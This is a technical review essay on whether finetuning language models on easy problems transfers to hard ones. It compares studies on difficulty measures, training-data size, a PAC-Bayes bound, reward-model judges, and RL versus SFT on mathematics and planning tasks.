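Some questions are in a difficulty band that doesn't match their grade level. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest band, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest band.

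A high-school statistics question in the hardest band of MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5 points. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537. The method is standard high-school material, but rounding down by mistake gives 1,536, which is one of the wrong options.

But the low correlations don't prove that people and models find different things difficult. Answer length and number of steps are only rough guides to what people find hard, and Hase and colleagues found that such measures agreed poorly even with one another. The −0.08 correlation also comes only from problems at the hardest level of MATH. Correlations tend to be weaker when the full range of difficulty is missing, although answer length still had a correlation of 0.56 on the same problems.

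*Easy2Hard-Bench* compared human judgements with the IRT ranking more directly. Five people looked at each pair of questions and chose the harder one. Their majority choice matched the IRT ranking for 94% of the pairs from GSM8k, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions. Guessing would match 50%. The number of solution steps in GSM8k has a correlation of 0.49 with IRT difficulty, which corresponds to agreement on roughly two-thirds of pairs. People therefore seem to predict a problem's difficulty for models much better than a count of its steps does.

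The 94% is probably too high, though. According to Kordi and colleagues, *Easy2Hard-Bench* chose the models for its IRT ranking by searching for a group that agreed well with human judgements, so some of the agreement results from that choice. The lower figures for ARC and Winogrande may partly reflect the participants' uncertainty, since many found those pairs hard to rank. No participant reported that problem with GSM8k.

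Models sometimes solve a hard question but fail an easier one, even when the order of difficulty is beyond dispute. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one requires everything the easy one does and something more. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard question is how many windows those bedrooms have in total if each has two.

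The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy question given that it has solved the hard one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, at 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics but only 88.1% in programming. It solved 85.5% of all the easy programming questions, so it was only slightly more likely to solve an easy question when it could solve the harder version. Its mistakes on easy mathematics questions included misreading the question and continuing to calculate after reaching the answer, which a count of steps would not predict.

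Yang and colleagues also finetuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8k problems, varying the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, but it was higher with a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems than with hard problems alone. Consistency measures how reliably a model solves easier versions of problems it can already solve, so this result doesn't conflict with those of Hase and colleagues. It also fits Kordi and colleagues' conclusion that training data should cover a range of difficulties.

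### How far apart are "easy" and "hard"?

If human ratings are only loosely related to model difficulty, a study that uses them tests a smaller gap in difficulty than it seems to. For a rough estimate, suppose that both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. If a researcher trains on the 30% of questions that people rate easiest and tests on the 30% they rate hardest, the two groups' average model difficulties differ by only 0.7 standard deviations. If the researcher instead uses the easiest and hardest tenths by model difficulty, the averages differ by 3.5 standard deviations, five times as much.

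Models might then do well on the hard test questions because some of the "easy" training questions are hard for them. That would fit with Kordi and colleagues' finding that gains were largest when the training and test questions were similar in difficulty.

But human ratings can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also split questions by minimum description length, which is based on the answers of small models, and SGR stayed high. In the example above, the easiest and hardest 30% on a perfect model-based scale would be 2.3 standard deviations apart, about two-thirds of the widest gap in the other study. Minimum description length is far from perfect, since it comes from only four models, but it should still give a larger gap than most of the human ratings.

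*Easy2Hard-Bench* also found that transfer was strongest near the training difficulty, but it measured the difficulty of its competition mathematics problems by the percentage of students who solved each one, without using models. So human measures of difficulty can show the same pattern if they are based on real results and the bands are narrow. Narrow bands may matter more than whether people or models provide the ranking.

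However, *Easy2Hard-Bench* compared its models with one trained on mixed problems, and a model that scores lower than that one may still have improved on its own zero-shot score. The paper therefore supports the claim that transfer is strongest between problems of similar difficulty, but it doesn't show that training on problems of very different difficulty does harm.

### Are the hardest questions faulty?

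Some questions may look hard only because the official answer is wrong. When strong models choose the right answer, the scoring counts it as a mistake, and the question is rated harder. This can concentrate the errors among the hardest questions. If 1% of the questions in a dataset have wrong official answers and all of them land in the hardest tenth, 10% of the questions in that tenth are faulty.

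Kordi and colleagues looked for such errors by reading samples from the hardest bands, and found no sign of a systematic problem. In GSM8k, they found five questions with wrong official answers, just under 4% of the hardest band. Errors at that rate could hide little transfer. If training on easy questions raised a model's accuracy by ten points on the questions with correct official answers, and the model never gave the wrong official answers, the measured gain would still be about 9.6 points.

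Wrong answers in the hardest band could matter more when the model trains on that band, because it then learns from them. They might partly explain why models trained on hard questions do poorly on easy ones, but they don't explain why training on easy questions fails to help with hard ones.

The check is less reassuring for MMLU-Pro. Its hardest band has about 1,200 questions, many of which require expert knowledge to verify. A more complex IRT model could help find suspicious questions by estimating how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. A question that strong models fail as often as weak ones may well have a wrong answer key. The Rasch model cannot pick out such questions because it assumes every question separates strong and weak models equally well.

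### Can both studies be right?

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Hase and colleagues also saw weaker transfer to college questions when they trained on third-grade questions instead of eighth-grade ones. The studies disagree about whether training on data much easier than the test questions still helps.

The results on ARC may not conflict, because the difficulty of the training questions made no difference in either study. Hase and colleagues found that easy, medium and hard examples worked equally well, and Kordi and colleagues found that every difficulty band was about equally unhelpful. If easy and hard training each raise a score from 90% to 91%, SGR is 100%, but a chart of gains over the baseline shows only one percentage point.

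The choice of starting model can affect the measured transfer even more. Suppose a base model scores 40% on hard questions, while the instruct version scores 50% because it has already been trained to answer questions. Both score 48% after finetuning on easy questions and 53% after finetuning on hard ones.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot baseline | 40% | 50% |
| After easy training | 48% | 48% |
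| After hard training | 53% | 53% |
| Gain from easy training | +8 points | −2 points |
| SGR | 62% | −67% |

The two models are equally good after finetuning, but training on easy data looks fairly successful for the base model and harmful for the instruct model. This is only because the instruct model had already gained ten points before the experiment began.

Something similar probably happened on ARC, where instruction tuning may already have provided the roughly six-point gain that ten examples gave the Llama-2-70b base model. The control with trivially simple examples suggests that real examples do more than demonstrate the format, but instruction tuning also covers much more than the format.

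Instruct models also have more existing ability that finetuning can damage. When Kordi and colleagues finetuned on the official answers or solutions in MATH, every model's score fell well below its baseline. They replaced as many solutions as they could with correct ones generated by Qwen 2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B, to bring the training text closer to what the models would write themselves. The drop was evidently caused by the style of the original solutions, not the difficulty of the questions. A similar mismatch in style might explain some of the losses on other datasets, such as the poor results for Llama models on GSM8k.

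The fix may also have affected the comparison between bands. A solution could be replaced only if one of the two models solved the problem, which is least likely in the hardest bands. Those bands probably kept more of the original solutions, which would make hard training data look worse than it is.

The amount of finetuning is another reason to expect losses in one study and not the other. Hundreds of updates to all the weights can damage the model's existing abilities far more than a few examples in a prompt or a dozen QLoRA updates can.

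The findings seem to conflict most on exam questions. Hase and colleagues found high-school examples almost as good as college ones, while Kordi and colleagues saw performance drop quickly on the harder half of MMLU-Pro. But Hase and colleagues' result is too imprecise to rule out a large loss. They also tested a smaller difficulty gap, within five subjects, and used questions from the older MMLU collection.

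A few examples of any difficulty may get a base model to use what it already knows, which would account for most of the gain that Hase and colleagues measured. Instruct models would already have had that benefit, so they would gain mostly from what the particular questions teach, which helps mainly with questions of similar difficulty. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tests it directly, because neither varies the starting model, the difficulty scale and the amount of training separately.

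### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would use the base and instruct versions of one model, such as Qwen 2.5 14B, on the same questions. MMLU-Pro is large enough for researchers to split each band of 1,203 questions in half, train on one half and test on the other. This would measure how well a model does on the hardest band after training on different questions from that band, a score that Kordi and colleagues lack. Researchers could then calculate SGR and the gain over the baseline from the same results.

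They would repeat the experiment with a human-based difficulty scale, with wider bands, and with fewer updates, changing one thing at a time. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Easy training helps the base model on hard questions but not the instruct model, although both end up with similar scores |
| Difficulty scale | Transfer is strong when people's ratings define easy and hard, and weak when models' answers do |
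| Width of the gap | Transfer is weak between the easiest and hardest tenths, but much stronger between the easiest and hardest 30% |
| Amount of training | Easy training helps after a dozen updates and does harm after several hundred |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Each difficulty band should also contain the same mix of subjects, so that changes of subject aren't mistaken for changes of difficulty.

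Two checks would need no new training. The first would use results from Kordi and colleagues, who tested the same hardest questions on models trained on the easiest band and models trained on the second-hardest band. Using the second-hardest band as a stand-in for hard training data would give an approximate SGR for every dataset where training on that band helped.

The other check would reuse the model answers that Hase and colleagues collected in the earlier study. Both studies include questions from ARC and GSM8k, so researchers could regroup those test questions by IRT difficulty. If easy and hard examples still worked equally well on the questions that most models get wrong, human ratings of the test questions could not explain the high SGR. Human ratings of the training questions still might, because an "easy" prompt could contain questions that are hard for models.

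## Does the best training difficulty depend on how much data there is?

Hase and colleagues mostly trained on 160 questions or fewer, and Kordi and colleagues on about 1,200 at most. The best difficulty for training sets this small may not be the best for much larger ones. Siyuan Liu and colleagues examine this in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* by varying both difficulty and data size.

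They began by splitting three datasets into thirds, treating problems with longer worked solutions as harder. They then finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, on each third separately. MATH500, the test for the two mathematics datasets, is a set of 500 problems from MATH. The scores are percentages:

| Training data | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
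|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | MATH500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | MATH500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The medium third was best for OpenR1-Math and the easy third was best for OpenMath, even though the model and the test were the same. The OpenMath result could be chance, since a lead of 1.6 points is only eight problems out of 500. The medium third's seven-point lead on OpenR1-Math is less likely to be chance.

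Liu and colleagues suspected that the amount of data caused such differences. They trained on samples of OpenR1-Math of various sizes, leaving out either the longest or the shortest 10% of solutions. Leaving out the longest helped when the sample was small and hurt when it was large. Leaving out the shortest made little difference with small samples but helped with large ones.

However, data size alone can't explain the results in the table. A third of the OpenMath sample is about 67,000 examples, and a third of OpenR1-Math is about 31,000. If more data favours harder problems, the best training difficulty should have been higher for OpenMath than for OpenR1-Math, but it was lower. The thirds are relative to each dataset, though, so the easy third of one may be as difficult as the medium third of another. A fair comparison needs the same difficulty ranges for every dataset.

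### Varying difficulty and data size together

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues grouped OpenMath examples into seven fixed ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range, they drew training sets of eight sizes, doubling from 1,000 examples to 128,000. They finetuned two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter version, on each of the 56 training sets. The score was the average gain over the base model on three mathematics tests, including MATH500 and the 2024 AIME.

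For a fixed amount of data, the gain rose with difficulty, peaked at an intermediate difficulty and then fell. The peak moved towards harder problems as the training set grew. At a fixed difficulty, more data helped until the gains levelled off, which happened sooner for easy data. The researchers found similar patterns with Llama-3.2-3B, and with science questions instead of mathematics.

If this is right, the high SGR values that Hase and colleagues found may be typical of small training sets and would fall as the sets grew. The grid doesn't test this directly, because its score is an average over tests of different difficulty.

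The grid also compares only narrow ranges of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether a mixture would work better than any single range. *Rethinking Data Selection* reports that difficulty scores are ineffective for choosing finetuning data when the model has to write out its answer, and puts more weight on how well the examples cover the task.

### Length and the number of updates

Solution length is a questionable measure of difficulty because it matched model difficulty poorly on some of Kordi and colleagues' datasets. It seems to work better on OpenMath, where a much larger model solved problems with long solutions less often.

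The length of training examples may also matter, apart from their difficulty. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) joined pairs of simple, unrelated problems into single long training examples and compared them with single difficult problems whose solutions were about as long. A 32-billion-weight model scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, or ten problems out of 30, after either kind of training. A test this small could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason not to attribute every effect of length to difficulty.

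Liu and colleagues repeated their grid with two other measures of difficulty: how improbable the written solution was under the base model, and how often a 72-billion-parameter model failed the problem. On both measures, the best training difficulty changed with the amount of data. When difficulty was measured by failure rate, the best problems for small training sets were those the large model failed less than 25% of the time, and the best for larger sets were those it failed 25% to 50% of the time. The hardest problems were never the best choice. These checks make the finding more credible, but they don't fully separate difficulty from length, because the problems that models fail tend to have long solutions.

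A more serious complication is that every model in the grid saw its training data only once, in batches of 64. A set of 1,000 examples therefore produced about 16 weight updates, and a set of 128,000 produced 2,000. Models trained on small sets of hard problems may have done poorly because they had too few updates, and more passes through the same problems might have fixed this.

Two other studies suggest that this matters a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how often the examples repeated. A 7-billion-weight base model averaged 39% on difficult mathematics and science tests after 32 passes through 1,600 long solutions, compared with 17% after a single pass through 51,200 solutions. Scores generally kept improving until the model could predict nearly every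 token of its training solutions.

Ren, Wang and colleagues found the same thing with a 14-billion-weight model in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, and one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. But eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches to keep the number of updates the same, gave 66.0%. So more examples still help, but some of the apparent need for more hard data in the grid may be a need for more training on that data.

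### Two ways to fail

To find out why the best difficulty shifts, Liu and colleagues turned to generated problems, where they could set the operation count exactly. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems from *Physics of Language Models* (2024). One problem asks how many hole punchers a rucksack has. Among several facts, some of them irrelevant, it states that:

- a travel backpack has 7 calculators
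- a multi-day pack has 8 times as many calculators as a travel backpack
- a rucksack has 22 times as many hole punchers as the other two bags have calculators together.

Each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the numbers stay small however long the problem gets. Here 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10, then 10 + 7 = 17, and 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6, the answer.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations, using 2,000 problems for each count, and treated the result as the base model. They then finetuned copies of it, each on problems with a single operation count, going through the data three times. They tested each copy on 50 problems at every count from 2 to 20.

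The patterns from the main grid appeared again, more clearly. Scoring each operation count separately also showed that easy and hard training data fail in different ways:

- After training on 6-operation problems, the model did better on easy problems and worse on harder ones.
- After training on too few 14-operation problems, the model did worse at every level, including on problems as hard as those it had trained on.

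Liu and colleagues call the first failure an extrapolation gap, because the model improves on its training problems but not on harder ones. They call the second a generalisation gap, because the model doesn't do well even on new problems similar to those it trained on. With more data, training on hard problems started to help with hard test problems, while training on easy problems still helped little.

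The first failure is the most relevant to easy-to-hard generalisation. The base model had already been trained on 6-, 7- and 8-operation problems, so finetuning on 6-operation problems alone narrowed the range of problems it was trained on. That could make it forget some of its ability on longer problems while teaching it little. A training set covering 2 to 6 operations might do less damage, but the experiment doesn't include one.

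The second failure also occurs with real mathematics problems. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) finetuned nine instruct models on long solutions written by a reasoning model. After 8,000 examples, the average score of the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, had dropped from 50% to 45%. After 16,000, it was well above 50%. A model with 1.5 billion weights needed 32,000 examples to slightly exceed its original score, and two of the smallest models hadn't recovered after 220,000.

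Luo and colleagues argue instead that the drop occurs because models quickly pick up the surface habits of long solutions, such as rechecking earlier steps, before they learn to use them well. After 8,000 examples, the share of answers with some rechecking or reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. The answers also got much longer, and each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. This probably explains part of the harm that long solutions do in the main grid too. It doesn't explain the iGSM results well, however, because the solutions there follow a fixed format with no rechecking or reflection.

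Further evidence comes from Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a variant of SFT that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. This reduces the influence of the hardest parts of each solution, so it should do less harm than standard SFT when hard data is scarce and help less when hard data is plentiful. Liu and colleagues found both effects on iGSM.

### The same problem can be easy for one model and hard for another

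The best difficulty also depends on the starting model. In the main grid, the 7-billion-weight model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the smaller one. On iGSM, Liu and colleagues compared the base model described above with one trained only on problems with 2 to 6 operations. The model trained on the wider range did best with harder finetuning data.

The iGSM comparison is more informative about the role of earlier training, because the two models have the same number of weights and the same original pretraining, and differ only in the practice stage. But one model practised on 14,000 problems and the other on 10,000, so the benefit may come partly from the extra practice and not just from harder problems.

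Ren and colleagues finetuned four base models from one family on the same 20,000 long solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on a broad range of tasks, including some outside mathematics, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse.

Differences between models may also explain an apparent exception to the rule that small training sets should be easy. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, compare published results for Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME. The model scored 16.5% before finetuning and 56.7% after finetuning on 1,000 carefully chosen, mostly difficult problems. Finetuning on the full pool of 59,000 problems they were chosen from gave 53.3%. Problems too hard for a 1.5-billion-weight model may be only moderately hard for a 32-billion-weight one. The 1,000 were also chosen for quality and variety, so the result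 doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. And on the hardest AIME questions, larger training sets generally gave much higher scores, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million.

### A bound on the test error

Liu and colleagues support their account with a result from learning theory known as a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this kind limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

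test error ≤ training error + C × √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C × TV

"Error" here means the model's average loss per token on the correct solutions, which the theory assumes is between 0 and C. There are n training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails for a randomly drawn training set.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far finetuning moves the model from its pretrained state. It compares two probability distributions, so the theory treats the weights as random before and after finetuning. This is reasonable because another run with a different random seed would produce different weights.

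The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of training and test problems differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common.

According to Liu and colleagues, harder training data tends to raise the KL divergence (KL), because the model has to change more to fit the data. It also tends to lower the total variation distance (TV), because it covers more of the hard test problems. More data shrinks the KL term but doesn't change the TV term.

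Suppose C = 1 and δ = 0.05. Easy data has a KL of 50 and a distance of 0.4 from the test problems, and hard data has a KL of 500 and a distance of 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice can change:

| | Easy data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| KL term, n = 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Distance term | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Total, n = 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| KL term, n = 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
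| Distance term | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Total, n = 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

With 1,000 examples, the two totals are almost equal, though the total for easy data is slightly lower. Hard data has the lower total from about 1,100 examples, and the gap is large by 100,000. The total for easy data can never fall below 0.4, however many examples there are.

With a stronger base model, the switch happens with fewer examples. If the model had to change less to fit the same data, so that KL was 20 for easy data and 200 for hard data, the totals with 1,000 examples would be 0.56 for easy data and 0.44 for hard data.

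### How much does the bound explain?

Liu and colleagues describe their use of the bound as "interpretive". The bound doesn't imply that harder data raises KL. They think this is plausible, but they don't measure KL or TV in their experiments. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model with a bound of 0.6 may still have a lower error than one with a bound of 0.4.

The limit may be too loose to rule anything out. With 200 examples, the total for hard data in the example would be 1.25, but with C = 1 the error can't be above 1 anyway, so the bound is vacuous. Real values of KL could be far higher than 500. Even with 128,000 examples, the KL term stays below 1 only if KL is below about 256,000, or 0.00017 for each of the 1.5 billion weights in the smaller model.

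*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes theory to model weights give vacuous results. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) got useful bounds for finetuned models with billions of weights, but only by severely restricting the finetuning. Their method can reduce the whole update to a single trainable number, and it made the finetuned models 14,796 times more compressible on average. Liu and colleagues used ordinary finetuning, so nothing suggests that their bound would be nearly as tight.

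A deeper problem is that the distance term should fall as training gets harder, but it doesn't change at all in the iGSM experiment, which shows the tradeoff most clearly. The test problems there are spread evenly over 19 operation counts, and each training set covers just one, so TV is 18/19, or about 0.95, whether the model trains on 6, 10 or 14 operations.

This happens because total variation ignores how similar two problems are. It treats a 7-operation problem and a 20-operation problem as equally far from a 6-operation one. The idea of an extrapolation gap still makes sense, and the separate scores for each operation count support it. But explaining the gap would require a distance measure that treats neighbouring difficulties as close.

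Other theories predict the same switch from easy to hard data for different reasons. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simple classifier that learns to separate two classes of points, where hard examples are those near the dividing line. When data is scarce, it is better to keep easy examples, because they show roughly where the line is. Once there is plenty of data to establish that, hard examples help to locate the line precisely.

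*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives an extreme version of this for linear models. If there are far more examples than the N numbers describing each one, the best strategy is to train on only the 2N hardest. With 40 numbers per example, that means training on the 80 hardest examples, even if thousands are available.

These theories are about selecting examples from a pool that resembles the test data, so they don't cover the case where every training example is easier than the test. But they suggest that the switch isn't specific to language models. Sorscher and colleagues also saw it in an image classifier they trained from scratch, so it doesn't require pretraining.

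Pretraining affects the bound that Liu and colleagues use only through the KL term. A better base model has to change less to fit hard data, which would explain why it can learn from harder problems. The distance term depends only on the two sets of problems. In the worked example with 100,000 examples, even a base model that fitted the easy data without changing would have a total of 0.41, almost all of it from the distance term. The bound therefore doesn't explain why pretraining would make easy data more useful for hard questions.

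It doesn't rule that out either. The distance term is a worst case that has to hold for every possible model, including one that gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong. A pretrained model may do much better than that, and if it does, the reason must be what it learned before finetuning or how finetuning changed it.

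## Does the method of finetuning change how far the transfer goes?

Most of the finetuned models described so far learned to write answers or solutions through SFT. Researchers can instead train a model to judge solutions, which may be easier than writing them, or finetune it with RL. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried both on MATH in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

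### Solvers trained on easy problems

Their starting point was Llemma, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, in versions with 7 and 34 billion weights. They finetuned it on worked solutions from two sources. A base version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and ChatGPT wrote those in MetaMath. These are the percentages of MATH500 that each solver got right:

| Model | Solutions | Trained on easy problems | Trained on all problems |
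|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7b | PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Llemma-7b | MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Llemma-34b | PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Llemma-34b | MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 |

The largest gap, 3.2 points, is 16 problems out of 500. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger with MetaMath because a model learns only the format from weaker solutions, but also learns how to solve problems from good ones. MATH500 covers all five difficulty levels, though, so the table doesn't show on which of them the 34b model did worse.

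For the 7b model, they also scored the 262 hard problems separately:

| Training problems | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| Hard only | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| All | 9.9 | 13.7 |

Training on easy problems worked about as well as training on hard ones, as Hase and colleagues would predict. But each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The model also failed at least 84% of the hard problems whatever it trained on.

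### How a reward model judges a solution

A reward model reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores the solution. Sun and colleagues built their reward models by adding a single-number output to Llemma, and trained them in two main ways.

The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each easy problem and trained an outcome reward model to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct.

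A process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution. Human annotators had already labelled the steps in PRM800K, and the researchers derived labels for MetaMath automatically from final answers. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Three steps at 0.9 each give a score of 0.73, but if the second step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

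A third version, trained on both kinds of data, classified whole solutions most accurately. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, where guessing would score 50%, it classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 71.7% for the outcome model and 63.5% for the process model.

A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be useful. It can score solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, and its mistakes matter less when it scores many solutions to the same problem.

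### Choosing among many solutions

When a solver generates many solutions to a problem, majority voting picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15 because its scores total 1.3, compared with 0.4 for 12.

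In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length in metres. The most common answer was 36, from dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units. It had 139 votes with a total score of only 11.3, while the correct answer, 10, had 99 votes with a total score of 23.7.

The 34b solver and a reward model, both trained only on easy problems, reached 52.5% on MATH500 with 1,024 solutions per problem. Much of the improvement over a single solution came from voting itself. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave 46.0% with the PRM800K solver and 43.4% with the MetaMath solver.

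Weighted voting beat majority voting by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easy levels. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalise from easy to hard better than solvers do. This doesn't quite follow, because majority voting already gets most easy problems right, which leaves a judge little to correct. A fairer test would compare judges trained on easy problems with judges trained on hard ones, as SGR does for solvers.

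Re-ranking also can't choose an answer that the solver never produces. For many level-5 problems, no sampled solution was correct, however many the researchers drew.

The method worked on programming problems too. The researchers trained a 34b solver and an outcome reward model on introductory problems only. Choosing the program that the reward model scored highest out of 16 samples solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single sampled program. It solved 3 of 100 competition problems, although at least one of the 16 programs was correct for 8 of them.

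### Training the solver against the judge

A reward model can also provide the rewards for RL, which let Sun and colleagues train on hard problems without using their answers. The solver attempted problems at every level, but on the hard ones its only reward was a score from a process model trained on easy problems. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes a solution more likely when its reward is higher than expected.

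These are the results for the 7b model, starting from SFT on easy problems:

| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| RL on easy problems, with known answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| RL on all problems, with known answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| RL on all problems, with answers for easy ones only and a reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

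The headline result is in the last row, where the MetaMath model scored 34.0% on the whole test, compared with 31.2% for RL with known answers at every level. But it solved only 26 more problems than the SFT model in the table, of which 23 were easy and 3 were hard (42 hard problems correct, up from 39). With PRM800K, the gain was 41 easy problems and 7 hard ones. RL made the solver much better at the levels with human supervision and only slightly better, if at all, at the levels without it.

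The top score also did not depend on rewards for hard problems. The researchers tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions. DPO on only the easy MetaMath problems produced the same scores, 53.8% and 16.0%. When they added the hard problems, with the reward model as the only judge, the hard score fell to 10.7%.

### Is judging easier than solving?

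For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding a route on a map that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without being able to generate right answers efficiently.

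Mathematics is a less clear case. A judge that learned to check steps on easy problems should also work on a hard problem that is just a longer chain of the same steps. It may not detect the misuse of a theorem that never comes up in easy problems. Even a judge that can check every step may misjudge a long solution, because small errors in its scores add up.

Tests on harder problems show a clear decline. *ProcessBench* (2024) measures how well models find mistakes in solutions from four sets of problems, of which OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the hardest. The scores below, which *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) compiles, combine accuracy on flawed and correct solutions:

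| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| 7b reward model trained on Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

PRM800K consists of solutions to MATH problems, so the problems in the last two columns go beyond that judge's training. Its score falls by 12 to 18 points on them. The decline may be slightly overstated, because *ProcessBench* warns that some human labels on olympiad problems may be wrong. The general-purpose reasoning model's score falls much less, which suggests that skill at solving problems also helps with judging them.

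*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, but it is weak evidence of good transfer. A 1.5B reward model trained only on MATH did about as well on olympiad problems as Skywork-PRM-7B, a larger reward model. Skywork-PRM-7B itself scores only 22.9 and 21.0 on the two hardest sets.

These results mean that a judge trained on easy problems becomes less reliable on hard ones, where people would need it most. They don't show that judges transfer worse than solvers, whose accuracy also drops sharply on hard problems. An unreliable judge is a greater risk in RL than in re-ranking, because RL pushes the solver towards whatever the judge scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) finds that wrong solutions a process reward model rated highly tend to be longer and have more steps than wrong solutions it rated poorly.

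### SFT and RL on the same easy data

The remaining comparisons use RL with known answers, so the judge's mistakes don't affect them.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compares four methods on planning problems. In one problem, the steps for mowing a lawn are fetching the mower (5 minutes), checking the petrol (5), checking the parts (15), starting the mower (5) and mowing (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest total is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

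A diagram of the plan has a node for each step and an edge for each rule about which step comes first. The complexity of a problem is the number of nodes plus the number of edges. The researchers trained Qwen models on 802 problems of complexity 14 or lower and then tested them on the full range. The four methods were:

- plain SFT on final answers, without any reasoning
- SFT on correct solutions from a larger model
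- SFT on the model's own correct solutions, over several rounds
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, with 16 attempts per problem.

Every method except plain SFT improved performance on problems harder than those in the training data, and GRPO did best. Accuracy still fell with every method as complexity rose.

Two of the three methods that worked are forms of SFT, so these results don't simply favour RL over SFT. Plain SFT differs from all three because it had no reasoning to learn from. It also did poorly when the training problems covered every complexity, where a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 23.6% with plain SFT and 53.8% with GRPO. Its failure on hard problems may therefore have little to do with the gap in difficulty. GRPO's lead over the other two successful methods is harder to interpret because GRPO also used much more computation.

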